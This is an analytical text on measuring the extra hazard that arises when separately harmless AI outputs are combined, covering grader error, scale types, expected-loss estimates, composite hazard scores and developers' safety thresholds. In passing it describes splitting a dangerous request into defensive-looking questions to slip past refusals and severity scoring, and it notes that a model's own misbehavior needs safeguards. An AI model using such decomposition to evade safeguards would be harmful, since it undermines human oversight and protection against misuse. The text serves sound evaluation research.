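For yes-or-no judgments, suppose that the grader wrongly reports a share f of failures as successes and misses a share m of successes. If these shares are the same for parts and whole, then

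measured difference = (1 − f − m) × true difference.

If a grader has a false alarm rate (f) of 5% and a miss rate (m) of 15%, true success rates of 10% and 40% are measured as 13% and 37%. The difference falls from 30 points to 24, and the ratio from 4 to 2.8. False alarms distort the measured rate most when success is rare. If a part's true rate is 1%, the measured rate is 5.8%, and most of the reported successes are mistakes. Evaluators can estimate f and m by having specialists check a sample of the judgments, then divide the measured difference by 1 − f − m to estimate the true difference.

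#### Ceilings and floors

A scale with a maximum can make the uplift look too small. If a grader rates hazard from 0 to 10 and gives the most dangerous part 8, the whole can't score more than 2 points higher, however dangerous it is. A scale with a minimum can make the uplift look too large, because if every weak part scores 0, the baseline is too low. Success rates have the same limits, so when a task is very easy or very hard, an uplift close to zero is weak evidence that combining the parts adds no hazard. Evaluators can check for these errors by counting the scores at either end of the scale and by including tasks of varying difficulty.

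#### Graders who have seen the whole

A grader may also judge a part differently after seeing the whole. The record that John bought a blood pressure monitor looks like an ordinary purchase, but someone who has just read the inference about his heart will see it as medical information. This raises the part's score and shrinks the gap. It also violates the definition of the hazard score, because the grader is scoring the part as if the user already had the whole.

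It is safest for different people to grade the parts and the whole of each case. If there are too few graders, each should see the parts first, although they may then guess how the parts fit together. A language model should grade each item in a new conversation with no record of the others. Evaluators can measure how much seeing the whole changes the parts' scores by having some graders score the parts before seeing the whole and others afterwards. A fixed correction for f and m would not remove this error, because it affects the scores for the parts but not the score for the whole.

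Combined outputs are hard to disguise from graders because they tend to be longer and better organized than fragments. Graders may then score items on how polished they are instead of how hazardous they are. Adding some finished documents made entirely from harmless parts would reveal this, since those documents should score low.

### What a report should state

A reader needs the following information to check an aggregation uplift and compare it with others:

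- what counts as one contribution, how many there were, and whether any safety check inspects the same units;
- who or what the user was, including the version and settings of any model, its ordinary resources, the time allowed and the number of attempts;
- who assembled the parts, and what the assembler produced without them;
- the number of successes and trials for every part, for the whole, for all the parts unassembled and for ordinary resources alone;
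- how the evaluators chose the best part, whether they used the same data to score it, and whether they chose it overall or in each case;
- the uplift as a difference, with lower and upper limits and the method behind them, and the two underlying rates next to any ratio;
- an upper bound for any rate measured as zero, and how many of the trials were really independent;
- how many combinations the evaluators tested, including those that showed no uplift;
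- how many runs ended in a refusal or ran out of time;
- who graded the results, what they had already seen, how often they were wrong on a checked sample, how many scores reached the end of the scale, and each grader's results separately;
- for any claim of synergy or interaction, the null model and the scale.

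## Comparing results across domains

Researchers report uplifts in very different fields in percentage points, but a larger uplift is not always more serious. The percentages measure how often attempts succeed, and a success does a different amount of harm in each study. In SCR-Bench, the average uplift was 32.2 points for pairs of skills and 82.8 points for endorsements. If a future trial found an uplift of only 10 points for a laboratory procedure that could help someone make a dangerous virus, that could be the most serious of the three results.

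### What a scale allows

The psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed the usual classification of scales in 1946. Three of his types matter here.

| Scale | Example | Strongest comparison it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Severity levels from 1 to 5 | A is worse than B |
| Interval | Temperature in °C | The rise from A to B is twice the rise from C to D |
| Ratio | Deaths, dollars, hours | A is twice as much as B |

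Aggregation uplift is the difference in severity between the whole artifact and its most dangerous part, so its size is meaningful only on an interval or ratio scale. An ordinal scale only ranks severity levels, so the uplift shows only whether the whole is more dangerous than that part. Suppose an expert uses a five-level ordinal scale and rates the most dangerous part of one artifact 1 and the whole 3, then rates the most dangerous part of another 4 and the whole 5. The uplifts are 2 and 1. Relabeling the top level from 5 to 10 would keep the levels in the same order, but the second uplift would become 6.

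*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used one ordinal scale to survey 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to misuse by malicious actors. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Readers can compare the probability of at least "severe" harm from two risks, provided the experts understood "severe" the same way for both. Averaging the levels as numbers from 1 to 5 would assume that the step from negligible to minor is as large as the step from severe to catastrophic.

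A success rate is on a ratio scale, since zero means no successes and 20% is twice 10%, but that isn't enough to compare harm across domains. Deaths and dollars of damage are also on ratio scales, and neither scale shows how many dollars of damage are as bad as one death.

### A reversal

Even when two results are both success rates, their ranking can depend on whether the formula uses a ratio or a difference. Suppose the best part gives a 1% chance of success in one domain and the whole gives 10%. In another domain, the best part gives 40% and the whole gives 70%. The first domain ranks higher by ratio (10 versus 1.75), but the second ranks higher by difference (30 percentage points versus 9).

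| Measure | From 1% to 10% | From 40% to 70% | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in points | 9 | 30 | 40% to 70% |
| Share of failures eliminated | 9% | 50% | 40% to 70% |
| Ratio | 10 | 1.75 | 1% to 10% |
| Rise in log-odds (natural logarithm) | 2.40 | 1.25 | 1% to 10% |

An evaluator who chose the measure after seeing the results could put either case first.

The difference is the right measure when attempts are equally common and each success does the same harm, but the harm per success usually differs across domains. With equal numbers of attempts, the rise from 1% to 10% does more damage than the 30-point rise only if each success in its domain is more than 30 ÷ 9, or about 3.3, times as harmful. That is easy to believe when comparing a virus with a stolen password, but it may not be when comparing two kinds of fraud.

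### Standardized effects, bits and time saved

A *standardized effect*, such as the Hedges' g in the meta-analysis of human–AI teams, divides the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Standardized effects work best when two trials test similar people on the same skill but mark them differently, say out of 20 and out of 100, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the marking scale.

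The standardized effect also depends on who took part. If everyone gains 10 marks, the effect is 2 in a uniform group with a standard deviation of 5, but only 0.5 in a mixed group with a standard deviation of 20. With success rates, the choice of standard deviation can reverse the ranking. If we use the standard deviation of the group with only the best part, a rise from 1% to 10% has an effect of 0.90 and a rise from 40% to 70% has an effect of 0.61. If we pool both groups' variances, as is common, the first effect falls to 0.40 and the second becomes 0.63.

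Bits suit comparisons between two privacy cases that involve the same kind of secret and the same population. When the populations differ, the same number of bits can carry different risks. For example, an answer that gives 5 bits about a person's identity narrows 64 candidates to 2, so one guess has a 50% chance of being right, but it narrows a million candidates to about 31,000, so a guess will almost certainly be wrong. Bits also don't measure the manual skill that laboratory work requires.

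*Skilled-human time saved* is the number of hours the material would save a competent person. This measure works well when labor is the main obstacle, as in writing thousands of personalized scam messages or searching a program for flaws. Hours are on a ratio scale and are the same length in every field. But if a novice would never finish without the material, the time saved is undefined. An hour saved on a minor fraud also counts as much as an hour saved on a weapon.

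Measuring time saved can also change how much of the hazard seems to come from combining the parts. In the example with 64 people, suppose an investigator can check candidates one at a time, at an hour each. Finding the right person takes 32.5 hours on average with no answers, 8.5 hours with one answer and one hour with all three. The best part saves 24 hours and the whole saves 31.5, so the aggregation uplift is 7.5 hours, less than a quarter of the total saving. For a user with one guess, the aggregation uplift was 0.9375 out of a total of 0.984, or 95%. The share is smaller for the investigator because someone who can keep trying gets most of the benefit from the first answer.

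### Money and expected loss

Money is a natural unit for fraud because victims can often say what they lost, but the totals are still uncertain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2024 with a recent estimate of about $500 billion a year in worldwide damage, which has a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Much of the gap comes from unreported crime and losses in other countries, but the larger figure also includes spending on defense.

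Money doesn't work as a common measure when the harm is death or the exposure of a secret, because someone has to decide how many dollars that harm is worth. Anterola and colleagues describe laws in California and New York that define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Dividing the dollar limit by the number of people gives $20 million per person, but treating that figure as a price would wrongly make a serious injury as bad as a death.

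*Expected loss* includes both how often people try and how much damage they do. For a combined output, the extra expected loss per year is

attempts per year × [h(whole) − h(best part)] × loss per success,

if the number of attempts and the loss per success stay the same whatever material people have. They may not, because a finished artifact could attract people who would never have tried with fragments. Anterola and colleagues' general formula therefore lets the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success all change.

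Expected loss is the best of these units for deciding where to spend money on safeguards, because it measures what a decision-maker wants to reduce. But it depends on the number of attempts and the loss from each success as well as the uplift, and the uplift is usually the best known of the three. Suppose a trial finds an uplift of 30 percentage points, with an interval from 20 to 40. If there are between 10 and 100 attempts a year and each success costs between $100,000 and $1 million, the extra loss could be anywhere from $200,000 to $40 million a year. Uncertainty about the uplift widens that range by a factor of 2, and uncertainty about the other two quantities widens it by a factor of 100. All three are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but making the trial ten times larger would hardly narrow the range.

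#### Estimates from experts

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, show where the uncertainty comes from. They modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing to espionage by well-resourced groups. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per success to give an expected annual loss in dollars. Estimators saw tasks from two cybersecurity benchmarks and were asked how these factors would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve the tasks. Nine human experts made estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, while language models playing the part of experts made them for all nine kinds of attack.

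The language models' estimates of the chances of success, which evaluators can test, were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities that evaluators can't test, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about chances, perhaps because a chance can't exceed 100% while a quantity has no upper limit. When Murray and colleagues combined the factors, the human and simulated estimates of how much AI increases the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

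With AI systems of October 2025, the expected loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two. The simulated experts explained the decreases by saying that poor AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also point to a technical cause. The simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than those in the baseline, which lowers the average when the baseline includes rare, very large losses. Even the direction of a result can therefore depend on how the estimators express their uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and published them partly so that experts could see where they disagree.

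#### Cyber in dollars, biology in deaths

Anterola and colleagues build on this method to compare the danger thresholds of several AI companies. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion a year to cyber losses. That figure depends heavily on their assumptions:

- It is proportional to the $500 billion estimate of present losses. At the ends of that estimate's range, it would be about $14 billion or $136 billion.
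- About $49.7 billion comes from phishing, fraudulent business emails and common malware. Anterola and colleagues chose how to divide the baseline among attack types, so this share is not an independent finding.
- They assume that AI doesn't help defenders. If defensive AI prevented 75% of the added losses from those common attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.
- They add up the attack types as if they were separate, although stolen passwords from one attack can make another possible.

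The total exceeds the $1 billion reference in every case above, so its precise value doesn't affect that conclusion, though it would matter a great deal in a comparison with another domain. Leaving out links between attacks is particularly unfortunate in a study of combinations, because the sum then excludes any hazard that needs the results of two attacks.

The proposed common unit gives a rough figure for cyber but none for biology, although these are the two domains a decision-maker would most want to compare. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe their frequency, their chance of success or their usual harm. Biological harm is also stated in casualties, to avoid a disputed conversion into dollars.

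The choice between a ratio and a difference matters in Anterola and colleagues' model of a biological attack, which multiplies the chances of success at six stages: planning, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and avoiding detection. Suppose that some material raises the chance at the planning stage from 0.5 to 1, while the chance of passing all the other stages is 0.001. The overall chance doubles from 0.0005 to 0.001, just as it would if the material had doubled the chance at the hardest stage. The difference is only 0.0005, which fits their argument that help with planning may matter little while the physical stages remain so hard. But if a successful attack would kill a million people, that difference adds 500 expected deaths per attempt. Help with planning stops mattering only when planning is already almost certain to succeed. Anterola and colleagues think AI has brought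 planning close to that point, but then their argument depends on that claim rather than on the difficulty of the later stages.

### Composite scores

Another approach is to rate several aspects of an output and combine the ratings. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, do this for questions from 12 disciplines, including chemistry, computer science, psychology and law. An answer's score is

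S = H × R × (E + N) / 8.

H is the severity of the question, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it answers. E, for *executability*, measures from 1 to 4 how completely the answer describes what to do. N, for *net-new risk*, measures from 1 to 4 how much the answer adds to what people can easily find. A refusal scores 0, and an answer scores between 0.25 and 5.

The formula multiplies levels that are ranked but don't measure how much one differs from the next. A weak answer to a question of the highest severity (H = 5, E = 2, N = 1) scores 1.875, while a complete answer to a question of severity 2 (E = 4, N = 4) scores 2. If each severity level meant ten times as much harm as the one below and the levels were numbered 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the weak answer would score 3,750 and the complete one 10. Li and colleagues report that research agents, which search and combine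 many sources, had an average score 32.3% above that of standard models. That percentage also depends on the numbers assigned to the levels, although the agents may well be more dangerous.

Using one severity scale across disciplines assumes that a given level means similar danger in each. Li and colleagues sort each question by how strictly authorities regulate its subject and by how hostile its purpose appears. Their top regulatory tier includes both the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents and software flaws that score 9.0 to 10.0 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a severity scale from 0 to 10. But the base CVSS score doesn't account for how many people use the software, so a severe flaw in an obscure program is in the same tier as nerve agents. Different organizations created the chemical controls and CVSS for different purposes, and sharing a tier doesn't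 establish that their top categories are equally harmful.

Experts agreed more on the separate ratings than on a single judgment of harm. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, was 0.81 for executability and 0.77 for net-new risk, but only 0.57 for overall harmfulness. It was 0.83 for the composite. This supports rating the aspects separately, but it doesn't show that the formula weights them correctly, because people who follow the same arbitrary rule will also agree.

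#### Scoring parts with a composite

SciHazard accounts for combination in its rating of net-new risk, which includes a *synthesis barrier*, the difficulty of bringing scattered information together. An answer can receive a high rating even if each claim in it is public. But the rating also covers how hard the individual facts are to find, so the final score doesn't isolate the effect of combining them.

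Severity levels can also exaggerate the uplift when evaluators score parts. A question with a purely defensive purpose always has severity 1. If somebody splits a request of severity 5 into several questions that all look defensive, no answer can score more than 1, even if it contains nearly all of the forbidden procedure. The assembled result could score 5, for an apparent uplift of 4. Evaluators can avoid this by scoring every part with the severity of the final goal. The nearly complete answer would then also score close to 5, and the uplift would be near zero.

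#### Scores that only give an order

In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) are more explicit about what their scores mean. They tested 11 language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, rated each answer from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information, and combined the four ratings with the formula for Bliss independence. They call the results "ordinally meaningful risk scores" and warn that these are not probabilities of real harm. They also say the scores should not be used to claim that one dimension of harm is intrinsically more serious than another.

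Their analysis relies on calculations that an ordinal scale doesn't support. For each model, they convert each combined score H to −ln(1 − H) and average the results for the worst 5% of prompts. They describe the difference between two models' averages, 1.69 and 5.73, as more than a threefold increase in harm. On the original scale, the same models average 0.772 and 0.994, an increase of less than a third.

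The conversion can change which model looks worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 3.868 on the converted scale and Qwen3-235B averages 3.895, but on the original scale Gemini averages 0.971 and Qwen averages 0.967. This can happen because the conversion preserves the order of individual answers but not necessarily the order of averages. The differences are too small to matter for choosing a model, but the reversal is a reason for evaluators with ordinal scores to compare answers or count how many exceed a certain level, and to be wary of averages.

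### How different fields judge combinations

Computer security and government secrecy both had rules for combinations before AI developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but these rules and thresholds don't measure the same thing.

#### Chained software flaws

The user guide for version 3.1 of CVSS gives an example with two flaws. Flaw A lets someone with an ordinary account on a computer take it over. Flaw B lets a remote attacker without an account run code with limited effects, if a user of the computer takes some action. An attacker can use B to get in and then A to take control. To score the chain, the guide takes the ease of access from B and the damage from A. It also advises analysts to list the separate flaws and their scores beside the chained score.

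With the CVSS formula, flaw A scores 7.8, flaw B scores 6.3 and the chain scores 8.8. Subtracting the highest separate score gives a gap of 1.0, but the two scores apply to different attackers. A's score is for an attacker who already has an account, while the chain's is for a remote attacker who has none and gets nothing from A alone. For the remote attacker, B is the most dangerous part, so the gap is 2.5. The chain and A both fall in the "high" category, from 7.0 to 8.9, so a report that gave only categories would show no gap.

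#### Compilations of unclassified information

Section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, lets US officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the compilation reveals an additional association or relationship. That connection must meet the order's standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it.

This closely resembles the yes-or-no test for harmless parts and a harmful whole. It doesn't require synergy, because an association can emerge from facts that narrow down the possibilities one after another, like the building, shift and grade in the example with 64 people. Officials must still make some judgment of harm, because the order's standards include expected damage to national security. But the order grades damage only in words ("damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret).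 An official can decide that a compilation is secret without estimating how much more dangerous it is than its parts, and the scheme doesn't help compare the compilation with a chain of software flaws.

#### AI developers' thresholds

AI developers set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Anterola and colleagues quote thresholds from three companies, dated from April 2025 to April 2026.

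| Developer | Biology (lower threshold) | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | None |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
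| OpenAI ("High") | Meaningful help for novices to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Removing obstacles to large-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |

OpenAI's "High" threshold can't mean the same amount of danger in biology and cyber. The biological threshold compares people with and without the model, while the cyber threshold describes what the model can do. A model could therefore reach the cyber threshold without giving attackers much uplift, if they already had good tools. The consequences also differ. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version of the company's safety policy, "High" leads to security controls and safeguards against misuse in both domains. In cyber, it probably also leads to safeguards against the model's own misbehavior when OpenAI uses it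 widely inside the company.

None of the quoted thresholds mentions a hazard that arises only when someone combines outputs from several models or accounts. OpenAI's cyber threshold covers a single model that combines the steps of a whole attack and carries it out, but several models that each contribute one harmless-looking step could stay below every threshold in the table.

OpenAI also has a "Critical" cyber level, which a model reaches by finding and exploiting serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for its Astra model, and in September it confirmed the level in *Path to Astra*. According to the commentary, the 2025 policy had not specified what should happen at Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety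 rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that the company was rewriting the policy, so its thresholds may change.

### One scale, separate thresholds or a profile

Supporters of a common scale argue that decision-makers already compare domains whenever they divide a budget, and that explicit numbers let others challenge their assumptions. Murray and colleagues note that nuclear power and aviation moved from verbal to numerical risk assessment for similar reasons. A common scale requires somebody to decide how many dollars a death is worth and how many exposed medical records are as bad as a death. It also requires estimates of how often attacks occur, which for biology are mostly guesses. When these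 judgments and estimates are combined into a single figure, a reader may mistake a difference between two guesses for a difference between two measured uplifts.

Thresholds within each domain avoid these conversions. Specialists can use the measure that suits their field, and a company knows in advance when it has to act. But thresholds don't help anyone choose between two domains when both are above their thresholds or both are just below them. They also leave out risks that have no threshold. OpenAI, for example, handles risks from persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework.

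Thresholds can also be unclear because of their wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 developers, and all 12 got less than 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Many policies used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

The consequences of a result also depend on the company's policy. Anterola and colleagues describe a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that GPT-5.5 completed in 2 of 10 runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in cyber and introduced safeguards. Mythos Preview's stronger result triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy because the policy had no cyber threshold.

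Anterola and colleagues propose that every developer act when a model's completion rate on this test is distinguishable from zero. They require the lower limit of an exact confidence interval to be above zero, to prevent a single lucky run from triggering action. But a single success is always enough to put this limit above zero. With 1 success in 10 runs, it is about 0.25%. Requiring a limit above, say, 5% would take more evidence, but someone would then have to justify choosing 5%.

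A profile reports several measures side by side without combining them. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a partial version, with an overall safety grade alongside separate scores for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's models score higher than xAI's overall (67.5 and 59.6 out of 100), but xAI's score higher on cyber (71.2 and 67.9). The grade alone would therefore mislead someone who cares mainly about cyberattacks. The overall scores match the plain average of the four domains, so a point for manipulation counts as much as a point for weapons.

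Emmerson and colleagues also let readers replace each item's average score with its worst score across different wordings and situations, which lowers the 18 models' scores by 14 to 37 points. SciHazard's results show a similar need for more than one number. OpenAI's o3 refused 82.2% of dangerous questions and GPT-5.4 refused only 18.8%, so o3 has the safer average score, 0.60 compared with 1.44. But the answers o3 did give were more dangerous, averaging 3.37 compared with 1.78 for GPT-5.4. An attacker who can get around refusals should therefore prefer o3, which the overall average doesn't show.

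A profile leaves the weighing to the decision-maker, who often has little time. Readers may also look only at the top line. In a survey of 21 people who tried Emmerson and colleagues' dashboard, 20 reported understanding what a score represented, but only 10 reported understanding what it did not represent. The participants were volunteers whom the researchers could easily reach, and nobody tested their understanding.

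For aggregation uplift, a profile is the best starting point. It should give the rates and the difference for each domain, with a separate estimate of the harm per success. A decision-maker ranking two domains can then work out how unequal the harms would have to be to reverse the order, as with the factor of 3.3 above. If one success is plausibly a thousand times as harmful as the other, a rough estimate is enough. If the harms could be anywhere from equal to ten times apart, the measured uplifts don't determine the ranking, and a better estimate of the harm would help more than another trial.
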